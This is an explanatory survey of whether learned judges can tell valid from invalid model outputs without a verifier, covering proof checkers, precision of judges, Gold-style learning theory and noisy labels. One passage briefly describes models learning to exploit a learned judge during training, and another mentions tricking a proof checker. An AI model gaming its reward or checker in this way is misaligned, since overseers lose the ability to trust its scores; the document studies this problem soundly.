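# Can learned models distinguish valid from invalid outputs without a verifier?

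## What it means to judge an output without a verifier

A verifier is a procedure outside a model that correctly decides whether any given output is valid, meaning that it meets the standard of its task. Arithmetic and formal logic have verifiers. Much of what people ask of language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text how to produce more of it) has none, so people or another trained model must judge the outputs. Learning theorists have proved theorems about whether a model can learn to judge from examples when no procedure settles every case, and experimenters have tested this by training models. Whether a model can learn to do so depends heavily on what it is shown.

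People can judge a mathematical proof with or without a verifier. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released ten results that one of its models had found, including a theorem about two-player quantum games. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents each argument both as an English manuscript and as a certificate in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a program can check them. That program, Lean's kernel, is a small piece of code that tests the argument for gaps against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Someone who knows nothing about quantum games can run this check, but judging the English manuscript requires knowledge of the subject that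 few readers have. One of those few, Yuen (2026), recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* spending a couple of years of graduate school on it.

The two forms can also differ greatly in how long they take to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page prose draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with colleagues months before. Style used to give readers of prose proofs some help, since bad mathematicians tended to write badly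 too. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says AI has made this signal unreliable because its arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person has to read the statement to judge whether it is the theorem the author claims to have proved. Rute and Hernández (2025) discussed the difference between proving the wrong theorem and tricking the checker on the Lean community's chat forum. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that checked Alpöge's work certified "both the statement and the proof". The statement is much shorter than the proof, which is 17 million lines long.

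### Judges, labels and rewards

What counts as valid varies with the task. A valid statement is true, a valid proof is sound, and a valid program does what its user asked. An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. Masullo's draft argues for a statement that mathematicians now know to be true, but it may still contain a gap. For theoretical purposes, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats every plausible output as either valid or an error.

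A *learned judge* is a trained model that scores outputs or sorts them into valid and invalid, and it can be wrong. Many papers also call such a model a verifier, which blurs an important distinction between the two. In *self-verification*, a model judges its own outputs. A *label* marks an example as valid or invalid. Labels come from an expert, a verifier, or a comparison of the output with a *reference answer*, which is known to be correct.

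Imperfect verifiers, which are procedures that can err, fall between proof checkers and learned judges. Unit tests for a program are a common example. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such checks as one-sided: a program that fails a test is evidently wrong, but one that passes them all may still contain mistakes that nobody thought to test for. These checks are therefore prone to *false acceptance*, which means accepting an invalid output.

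The same division shows up in how companies train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model produces answers and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check. Where no check exists, developers can use a *reward model*, a learned judge, usually trained on human preferences, whose score is used to train another model or select among its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, because automatic checks capture a narrow notion of quality and subjective tasks still need human feedback. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes recent models' larger gains in code and mathematics to the availability of automatic checks, in remarks collected in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Writing and consulting offer no clean measure to train against. Much of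 the practical interest in the subject comes from the possibility that a good enough learned judge could provide one.

One reason to hope that models can judge outputs without a verifier is the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A model may fail to name the capital of a country but still recognise the right name when it sees it. Researchers measure the gap in ways that are not interchangeable. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it for any generator and judge, and treats self-improvement as the case where one model is both. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares the accuracy of a single answer with the accuracy of an answer chosen from several by majority vote. This measure can show a gap even when the model has not inspected any of the answers.

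### Four ways to lack a verifier

The phrase "no verifier" covers situations that have little in common. In experiments, a check often exists but the experimenter withholds it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on math problems with right and wrong solutions. SymPy, a program that does exact algebra, had verified the problems, but the models never received its results.

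Program termination is a harder case. Every program either stops or runs forever, and people can prove which for many particular programs, but Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing tools approximate and sometimes return no verdict. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. These properties include much of what people mean by "this program does what I asked", so coding, which people usually consider a checkable task, is only partly checkable.

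Proofs written in prose take a lot of expert effort to check. After trying its model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Many simple facts are also hard to check. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Kalai could easily spot the errors, but no general procedure exists for verifying everyone's birthday.

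Sometimes people disagree about the standard itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate factual and computational tasks from aesthetic ones, whose outputs "resist objective measurement". Two competent critics can read the same story and agree on what it contains but disagree about whether it is good.

A yes-or-no judgement of validity works when a check exists but is withheld. It also works for termination, because a program either halts or doesn't, even if nobody has settled which. It fits expert judgement less well. A prose proof may have a gap that its author could quickly close, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, admit that some real statements are hard to classify as accurate or inaccurate. Finer labels help a little. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of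 open-ended mathematics, human annotators marked each step of each solution. A yes-or-no judgement does not fit literary quality. Whether most readers on a given panel preferred a story has a definite answer, but it is a fact about the panel, and a model that learns to predict it has learned those readers' taste.

### What the learner gets to see

A second distinction, independent of the kind of task, concerns the examples. The rest of the subject turns on it.

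The learner may receive only *positive examples*. Karbasi and colleagues study a detector that observes an endless sequence of true statements and never sees a statement marked as false. They intend this to idealise pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues also assume in their theory that all the training text is valid, though they note that real text contains errors and half-truths.

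The learner may instead receive an *unlabelled mixture* of valid and invalid examples. Krestnikov's main training sets are a pure case, with 5,000 problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, in the same format. Web text is closer to this than to a collection of only true statements, but its proportions of valid and invalid examples are unknown, and its source and style give clues that Krestnikov's design deliberately removes.

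Finally, a model can learn from *labelled examples*. Kalai and colleagues define a problem called Is-It-Valid, in which a learner trains on equal numbers of valid outputs, marked with a plus, and errors, marked with a minus, and then classifies new outputs. The labels are only as reliable as their source. When they come from unit tests, for instance, the pluses are less reliable than the minuses, because a program can pass the tests and still be wrong.

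A claim that models can or cannot learn validity from data means little unless we know whether the data were only true statements, an unlabeled mixture of true and false ones, or statements labeled true or false. Collecting more data of either of the first two kinds does not add any statements labeled false.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a learned judge correctly classifies 90% of valid outputs and 90% of invalid ones. The chance that an output it accepts is valid depends on how many of the outputs were valid to begin with. The counts for 1,000 outputs are as follows.

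| | Half are valid | 5% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs accepted | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Invalid outputs accepted | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 450 of 500, or 90% | 45 of 140, or about 32% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on valid outputs and accuracy on invalid ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are valid. If p is the share of valid outputs, t the rate at which the judge accepts valid ones and f the rate at which it accepts invalid ones, precision equals pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). When p is small, (1 − p)f makes up most of the denominator unless f is also very small, so precision is low. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of valid outputs and 10% of invalid ones has 90% precision when half the outputs are valid. If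 only 5% were valid, it would have to cut its false acceptances from one in ten invalid outputs to about one in 190 to keep that precision.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report this effect in a real evaluation of a judge that looked for policy violations. Violations made up 8.3% of the examples. The judge caught 76% of them and cleared 85% of the harmless examples, but its precision was only 0.32. The positive class here is the violation, but the arithmetic is the same. They recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges because it does not depend on the proportion of each class in the test set. Plain accuracy can be high even for a useless judge. If 5% of outputs are valid, a judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

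But precision matters most to anyone who means to use the accepted outputs. A common procedure is to sample answers from a model until the judge accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that with unlimited sampling, the chance that the accepted answer is correct converges to the judge's precision. They measure a judge's usefulness as its precision minus the accuracy of the model that produced the answers. In the example above, this difference is 40 points in the half-valid case and 27 in the other.

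*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of success into two factors, the probability that the judge accepts anything and the precision of what it accepts. With 5% valid outputs, our judge accepts 14% of what it sees, so it accepts at least one of 20 independent samples about 95% of the time. Further sampling can add very little, and success stays near 32%. For the same reason, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives precision more priority over recall (the share of valid outputs accepted) as the number of candidates grows and missing some valid ones matters less.

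Any such score needs the right baseline. *Hard2Verify* reports that models agreed with the annotators about their own steps more often than they produced correct steps, and takes this as grounds for optimism. But a judge that passed every step would have agreed with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so this is a low baseline. Davidson and colleagues use a stricter one, subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict. If nine in ten candidates are right, a judge must score above 90% to get any credit.

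A score also depends on which invalid outputs the judge faced. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a judge asked about the capital of France, which will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London". On difficult reasoning problems, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found balanced accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. It attributes this to judges solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Such a judge relies entirely on its ability to solve the problem. If it always picks a wrong option on a three-option question, it rejects every correct answer. If the wrong answers it sees are spread evenly over the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, and its balanced accuracy is 25%.

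### Hidden answers and missing answers

Every number in the previous section depends on knowing which outputs were valid. This requires a collection of examples with known labels, which Collot and colleagues call a golden set. Lu and colleagues are interested in models that face new questions without access to the true answers, but they chose tasks with known answers because they could not measure results without them. All 2,328 programs that Sultan and colleagues used have a recorded verdict on whether they terminate. In almost every experiment on judging without a verifier, researchers withhold a known answer from the model and grade the model against it. Readers have to extrapolate from these results to cases where nobody knows the answer.

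Extrapolating from questions with known answers to the rest may be sound, but it needs an argument. The questions people have managed to settle are probably easier on average, and they or their close relatives are more likely to be in the training text. The problem is worst when the judge's verdicts feed back into training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observe that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far the stand-in for a verifier is from the true objective, so a rising score might mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to exploit the judge. To study this, they had to build a setting in which the true reward can be computed exactly.

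The partial remedy is an *audit*, a check that reveals the true label of a chosen output. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that observations during RLVR are in general insufficient to detect the errors that a verifier lets through, and they use audits to supply the missing information. How much an audit can do depends on why the verifier is missing. For proofs in prose and for most facts, one can pay an expert to check a random sample of the accepted outputs and use the results to estimate the judge's precision, subject to the expert's own mistakes. For termination, one can audit only the programs that somebody manages to settle, and the judge is probably less accurate on the others. For literary quality, an audit only adds another reader's opinion.

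## What can be learned from valid examples alone, and what labels change

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced *identification in the limit*, a model that learning theorists use to study what positive examples can teach. The main theorems about judging from examples still build on it. The model puts no limit on time or data, so a learner that fails in it usually lacks information rather than computing power.

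Gold's model is a game between a learner and an adversary, an imagined opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the true set K, then lists its members one by one. It can use any order and repeat members, but every member must appear eventually. After each item, the learner guesses which candidate is K and gets no feedback. The learner succeeds if from some point on it always gives the same correct guess, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

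Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and K is the even numbers. The adversary might begin with 8, 12, 6. The 8 rules out the multiples of 3. But the multiples of 1 are all the numbers, so no example from K can ever rule them out. A learner that works down the list and keeps the first candidate that fits the examples will stay on the multiples of 1 for ever.

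A more careful learner succeeds by always picking the narrowest candidate that fits the examples. It finds the largest number that divides everything it has seen and guesses the multiples of that number. If it sees 8, then 12, then 6, it guesses the multiples of 8, then of 4, then of 2, and it keeps that last guess from then on.

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify every candidate in a collection if and only if every candidate has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a candidate L is a finite set of members of L that no candidate strictly inside L contains in full. Once the learner has seen a tell-tale for L, it can guess L without the risk that the correct candidate is a smaller one inside it. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough by itself, since any candidate on the list that contains 6 also contains all its multiples.

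Many collections fail this condition. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how the adversary wins when the candidates are arithmetic progressions. The argument also works with a smaller collection, made up of the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set "n and up". Any finite set of integers has a smallest member m, so it fits inside "m and up", which is a proper subset of the integers. Therefore "all integers" has no tell-tale.

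The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner must eventually guess this, because it would be the right answer if the adversary continued this way for ever. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then lists −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is all the integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. Gold showed that identification also fails for the regular languages, which are among the simplest sets that computer scientists study. These are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

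### Certifying a model is as hard as naming the rule

Karbasi and colleagues adapted Gold's game to judging a language model's outputs. K is now the set of true statements, and each candidate Lᵢ is the set of statements that would be true in one possible world. G is the set of all outputs of a language model. The detector sees the members of K one at a time. After each one, it can check finitely many times whether an item x is in G or in a candidate Lᵢ, and then it must say whether all of G lies inside K. It succeeds if, for every K, every G and every order of examples, its verdicts are correct from some point on. For example, if K is the even numbers, the detector should accept a model that outputs the multiples of 4 and reject one that outputs the multiples of 3, because 3 is not in K.

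The detector's verdict applies to the whole model. Judging a single output is trivial in this setting. The detector can call it invalid until it appears in the stream of examples, and valid from then on. If the output is in K, it will eventually appear, and if it isn't, the verdict was correct from the start. The same method works for any finite set of outputs, though it only memorises a list. The task becomes hard when G is infinite, because the detector will never have seen all of it. The theorem is therefore about certifying a model, and is less relevant to judging one answer than the phrase "hallucination detection" suggests.

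Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection has a detector that works from positive examples if and only if it has a learner that identifies K. Given such a learner, the detector passes it each example and takes its current guess. At step t, the detector searches the first t items of the domain for one that is in G but not in the guess, and if it finds one, it reports that the model hallucinates. From some point on, the guess is K itself. If G lies inside K, the search then finds nothing. If G has a member outside K, that member has some position in the domain, so the search eventually reaches it and finds it at every step after that.

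The other direction, from detector to identifier, is more surprising because a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts and an identifier has to name a set. The identifier treats the candidates as if they were models. At step t, it takes the first t candidates, discards any that lacks an example seen so far, and runs the detector on each of the others, with that candidate in the role of G. It then guesses the earliest candidate that passes.

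To see that this works, suppose K first appears at position z on the list. Only finitely many candidates come before it, and each differs from K. If a candidate lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears as an example and eliminates it. Otherwise the candidate contains all of K and something more. The examples never eliminate such a candidate, but the detector eventually flags a "model" that outputs it as hallucinating. K itself fits every example, and from some point on the detector always accepts it. So the guess eventually settles on z. In the example of the even numbers, the examples eliminate the multiples of 3 and the detector eliminates "all numbers".

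Together with Angluin's condition, this tells us exactly which collections have detectors. The collection of multiples has one by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, because every candidate in it has a tell-tale, though they mistakenly give it as an example of a collection without a detector. The integer collection has none. Let G be all the integers, and let the adversary play as before, listing −1, then −2 and so on, each time waiting until the detector reports that G hallucinates. The detector has to report this every time, so in the end it has been wrong infinitely often.

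### Producing valid outputs can be easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's goal from naming K to generating new members of it. From some point on, every output must be a member of K that the learner has not yet seen. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite sets (one whose sets can be put in a numbered list).

Generating valid outputs is easy for the integer collection. Every candidate that contains n also contains n + 1, so the learner can output one more than the largest number it has seen and be right from the first step. But nobody can build a detector for the same collection.

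At step t, the general algorithm takes the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain every example seen so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The critical candidates are therefore nested, each inside the ones before, and the algorithm outputs an unseen member of the last one.

Eventually the examples eliminate every candidate before K that does not contain all of K. From then on K is critical. The last critical candidate is either K or a subset of K, so the algorithm's outputs are valid, even though it never identifies which of the nested sets is K.

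This reverses the generation-verification gap that people hope to exploit, in which judging is easier than generating. A generator can restrict itself to outputs that are safely valid, whereas a detector has to judge whatever model it is given. The safe outputs can be a very small part of the language. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

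Much of the advantage disappears if the generator has to cover all of K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, required its possible outputs to converge to exactly the unseen members of K. For a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, they proved this is impossible from positive examples alone whenever identification is impossible. Adding negative examples makes it possible for every countable collection.

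Covering only part of K is easier. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for every countable collection, a recent algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of K, measured along a fixed ordering of the items. Panigrahi and colleagues also construct an uncountable collection in which, for any algorithm, the adversary can choose a K and an order of examples so that the algorithm never outputs a valid string.

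### What labelled errors add

In Karbasi and colleagues' other theorem, the adversary gives the detector a list of every item in the domain, each correctly labeled as valid or invalid. With these labels, detection is possible for every countable collection.

The proof uses a detector that checks, at each step, whether any item labelled invalid so far is in G. It reports that the model hallucinates if one is, and that it doesn't otherwise. If G lies inside K, no invalid item is in G, so the detector is right at every step. If G contains an invalid item, that item appears with its label after finitely many steps, and the detector is right from then on.

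One labelled error can prove that a model hallucinates, but no finite number of true statements can prove this unless the learner also knows something about the candidates. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for detection and that their result helps explain why human feedback has been so useful in training.

I̶t̶ would be easy to read too much into this.

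The detector in this proof only checks a model's outputs against the labels seen so far. It doesn't predict whether unlabelled items are valid or use the list of candidates, so the proof works for any K. If a model has a million false outputs and none has appeared in the stream yet, the detector passes it, just as it would pass a model with no false outputs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a judge trained on finitely many labels to recognise a new kind of error. It also assumes a source that eventually labels every item in the domain correctly, which amounts to a slow verifier that labels items in its own order.

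Gold had already proved that a learner given labelled data can find a rule that is correct even for items it has never seen. The learner can guess the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each candidate before K disagrees with K about some item, and the label on that item eliminates the candidate, so the learner changes its guess at most z − 1 times before it settles on K. In the example of the even numbers, the label "3 is invalid" eliminates "all numbers".

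But that depends as much on the list of candidates as on the labels. If the list contains every finite set of numbers, then after any finite number of labels, some of the remaining candidates include the next unlabeled number and others don't. Gold's learner still settles on K eventually, but until then it has no basis in the labels for predicting whether a new number belongs to K. Finite-sample theory addresses how many labels are enough for a more restricted list.

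Positive examples sometimes already contain the labels. Suppose the domain contains the negation of every statement in it, and exactly one of the two is true in each possible world. Then no candidate can be a strict subset of another. If a larger candidate contained an extra statement, the smaller one would contain that statement's negation, so the larger one would contain both, which is impossible. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and a detector needs only true statements. When "Lyon is not the capital of France" appears, the detector can check whether the model outputs "Lyon is the capital of France."

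So the negative theorem is weaker for plain facts than it first looks, at least in principle, because the negation of a false statement can appear among the valid examples. In practice, people rarely write down negations such as "Lyon is not the capital of France." Negations don't help with proofs or programs, because a flawed proof has no negation that could appear among the sound ones.

### A verifier among the assumptions

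Kleinberg and Mullainathan, like Karbasi and colleagues, let the learner ask whether any item belongs to any candidate. A computer can answer these questions only if every candidate, including K, has a decision procedure. The list of candidates therefore provides a verifier for K from the start, and the learner's only problem is that it doesn't know which verifier is K's. Mehrotra and colleagues say generation is possible even for the collection of all sets that a computer program can enumerate. That is right if something answers the membership questions, but no program can answer them for all such sets.

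Without those answers, detection can be impossible even when identification is trivial. Suppose the list has a single entry, the set H of all programs that halt. The learner knows that K is H before it sees any examples, but detection is still impossible for any computer program that cannot ask about membership in H.

For any such detector, we can build an infinite set of programs G = {p₁, p₂, p₃, …}. Each program pₙ simulates the detector on G and halts if, at any step after the nth, the detector reports that G contains a program that never halts. (The simulation can produce the examples by running all programs in parallel and listing those that halt, and a standard theorem of computability allows the programs to refer to G.) If the detector reports a non-halting program infinitely often, every program in G halts, so the detector is wrong infinitely often. If it does so only finitely often,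 the programs from some n onwards never halt, so the detector eventually always accepts a set it should reject.

Knowing the rule is therefore not enough to decide whether an item satisfies it. The construction that turns an identifier into a detector fails when it has to check that an item lies outside the current guess. Running a program can show that it halts, but no general procedure can show that a program never will. Labels would solve this problem, but no procedure can supply them for every program that runs forever.

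The lack of a time limit also matters, because no fixed number of examples is always enough to identify K. Suppose there are two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before an odd-length one. A generator can still output even-length strings from the start, since they are valid in either case. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that every countable collection has a generator for which the number of distinct examples needed depends only on K, not on their order. But no algorithm that uses only membership questions can do this for every collection, even among collections of two candidates.

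The assumption that an adversary can choose the order of the examples is also strong. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to random data, but knowing how the data arise does help. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, notes that if the random process that produces the examples is fixed in advance, a learner can identify every set that a program can enumerate. An item's absence then counts against it if the item would probably have appeared by now had it been valid. For web text, nobody knows the process well enough to rely on this, and many true statements never appear.

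The last assumption is that K is on the list. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops this assumption and scores a guess by how much of the data it covers. If the whole domain is a candidate, a learner can then get the best possible score by guessing it, because the invalid items in that guess are "statistically invisible".

### Unmarked pairs and corrupted streams

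People often have information weaker than a label. For instance, they may know that exactly one of two contradictory answers is right, but not which one. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a stream of such pairs. Each pair contains one valid and one invalid item but doesn't show which is which, and every valid item appears in some pair.

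When each pair contains one valid and one invalid item, a rule and its complement fit the same pairs. If the pairs are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on, the valid items could be the even numbers or the odd ones. More pairs like these would not settle which, but a single label on the number 2 would. Detecting invalid outputs is also impossible from these pairs alone, because a model that outputs only even numbers is always right under one rule and always wrong under the other.

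The trouble goes beyond complements. Li and colleagues proved that a learner can identify a countable collection from correct pairs if and only if it meets two conditions. Every candidate must have a tell-tale, as before. And whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must share at least one item and together cover the whole domain. (They leave out the empty set and the whole domain as candidates, since neither can produce a pair.)

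The collection of rules "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3", "multiples of 4" and so on fails the second condition, although positive examples are enough to identify the correct rule. The pair {2, 3} fits both of the first two rules, since 2 is the valid item under "multiples of 2" and 3 is the valid item under "multiples of 3". The pair {6, 1} also fits both, with 6 valid under each. The adversary can build a complete stream out of such pairs, and the learner can never tell the two rules apart.

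False pairs make the requirements stricter. If up to k pairs may be false, any two candidates must share at least 2k + 1 items unless one contains the other, and tell-tales need a similar margin. The factor is two because the adversary can build a stream with k false pairs under one rule and k different false pairs under the other, so that both rules stay within the limit. If the number of false pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, any two rules fit some common stream.

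Pairs can also be more robust than positive examples. Suppose each candidate contains everything except one item. If a stream of positive examples may include one mistake, an adversary can list the whole domain, which fits every candidate equally well. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair contains the invalid item, so a learner can find it by counting how many pairs each item is missing from. This works with any finite number of false pairs.

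Karbasi and colleagues left open what happens to detection when some labels are wrong, but a small example shows that their theorem no longer holds as stated. Suppose the candidates for the true set include K and K with a single item x removed, the model outputs exactly K, and every item is labeled as if K were the true set. If K is the true set, all the labels are correct and the model does not hallucinate. If the smaller set is the true one, only the label on x is wrong, and the model hallucinates. The detector receives the same stream in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A weaker goal might still be achievable, and Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking only whether hallucinations make up more than some given share of the outputs.

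Generation is more robust to errors in the data. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that it remains possible for every countable collection if and only if the fraction of invalid examples tends to zero. This holds even if the stream contains infinitely many invalid examples and omits some valid items. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) considers generators that must succeed after a number of examples that does not depend on their order. Under that requirement, a single invalid example makes generation impossible for some uncountable collections, but any collection that allows generation with one invalid example also allows it with any larger finite number. Every countable collection allows generation with any finite number of invalid examples.

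Coverage is more fragile. Mehrotra and colleagues found that when there are infinitely many invalid examples, however rare, no algorithm can guarantee coverage of a positive share of K for every countable collection. They restored the guarantee by assuming that easy examples come before hard ones and that the fraction of invalid examples tends to zero.

The share of errors in web text is unlikely to fall to zero as more text is collected. If it stays constant, a generator can fail even when there are only two candidates for the set of valid outputs. Suppose these are the even numbers and the odd numbers, and half the examples are invalid. The stream 1, 2, 3, 4, ... fits both candidates, and any number the generator outputs is valid under one and invalid under the other.

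## What unlabelled mixtures, noisy labels and agreeing judges can determine

In Gold's game and its later variants, an adversary chooses the examples. Statisticians usually assume instead that examples come at random from a fixed source, which makes the learner's task easier. The learner can then measure how often each kind of item appears, and it only has to find a judge that is nearly always right.

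Knowing what share of an unlabelled mixture is valid may not be enough to identify the valid outputs. Suppose a batch contains ten kinds of output in equal numbers, each kind either wholly valid or wholly invalid, and the learner knows that 80% of the batch is valid. Two of the ten kinds must be invalid, and there are 45 ways to choose them. A larger batch gives better estimates of how common each kind is, but it doesn't narrow the choice, because all 45 options fit those frequencies equally well.

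Features of the outputs don't help either. Suppose 80% of the proofs in a batch are valid and half the batch cites a published theorem. The citing proofs might include 60% of the valid proofs and 10% of the invalid ones, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. But 40% of the valid proofs and 90% of the invalid ones would also give 50%, so we can't tell from this total whether a citation makes a proof more or less likely to be valid.

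Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that if valid and invalid items don't overlap, no correction to the usual training loss gives an unbiased estimate of every classifier's error from a single unlabelled mixture, even when the learner knows the share of valid items. A learner can still cluster the items, but the clusters aren't guaranteed to separate valid from invalid, since a batch of proofs, for example, might divide most naturally into algebra and geometry.

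### A second batch

Now add a second batch in which only 40% of the proofs are valid and 30% cite a published theorem. Let v be the share of valid proofs with a citation and i the share of invalid ones. The two batches give two equations:

0.8v + 0.2i = 0.5

0.4v + 0.6i = 0.3

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives i = 0.1, and then v = 0.6. So 60% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones have the feature.

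The arithmetic is the same for any feature, including "this judge accepts the proof". If a judge accepts 50% of the first batch and 30% of the second, we can calculate that it accepts 60% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones, without knowing which proofs it got wrong. If half the proofs it judges later are valid, its error rate on them will be 25%. Lu and colleagues showed that two batches are enough to estimate any classifier's error rate this way, and turned the estimate into a training method. The estimate requires three numbers: the share of valid items in each batch and the share among the items to be judged later. On synthetic data, with batches that were 90% and 40% positive, the trained classifier was almost identical to one trained on the same amount of fully labelled data.

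The known shares take the place of labels here. If someone had mixed up valid and invalid, so that the true valid shares were 20% and 60%, the same counts would imply that the feature appears in 10% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. If the valid shares were 90% and 50%, it would appear in 55% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones. The counts fit all three pairs of shares, and *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021), which extends the method to more than two batches, notes that unlabelled data cannot reveal the shares without further assumptions. To know that a batch is 80% valid, someone must have checked a sample of it or built it from items whose validity they knew.

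A learner that knows only which batch has more valid items can still reach the best possible balanced accuracy, with enough data, by accepting whatever is more common in that batch. In the example, the feature is 20 points more common in the first batch than in the second. This equals the difference in the batches' shares of valid proofs, 0.4, times the 50-point difference in how often the feature appears in valid and invalid proofs. The learner needs the actual shares only to estimate error rates or to adjust for a different mix of items. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) starts from one such comparison between batches and estimates the shares from examples that it can classify with confidence.

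The batches' shares also have to differ enough. A one-point error in the feature's measured rate in the first batch moves the estimate of v by 1.5 points when the shares are 80% and 40%, but by 10.5 points when they are 62% and 58%.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Two such batches amount to a data set with noisy labels. If everything in the first batch is labelled valid and everything in the second invalid, 20% of the "valid" labels and 40% of the "invalid" labels are wrong. Learning theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, starting with a simpler kind of error. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) assumed that each label is flipped with the same probability n, below one half, independently of the item and of the other labels.

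A judge disagrees with a label when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If the judge's true error rate is e and a fraction n of the labels are flipped, its observed error rate is e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n, which equals n + (1 − 2n)e. Observed error therefore rises linearly with true error, as the following figures show.

| True error of the judge | Observed, 20% of labels flipped | Observed, 40% flipped | Observed, 50% flipped |
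|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% | 50% |

The most accurate judge still scores highest on noisy labels as long as the noise rate n is below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the judges keep their order even if none of them is perfect. When n is one half, the labels carry no information, and when it is higher, a judge that gets every answer wrong scores highest.

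Learning from noisy labels takes more data, because noise shrinks the differences between judges. Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate judges, one of them perfect, and wants to be 95% sure of choosing one with an error below 5%. With correct labels, about 200 random examples are enough. The bound in Diochnos guarantees success with about 23,500 examples if n may be as high as 0.2, and with about 212,000 if it may be as high as 0.4. Fewer may be enough, but the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2n)², so it rises steeply as n approaches one half.

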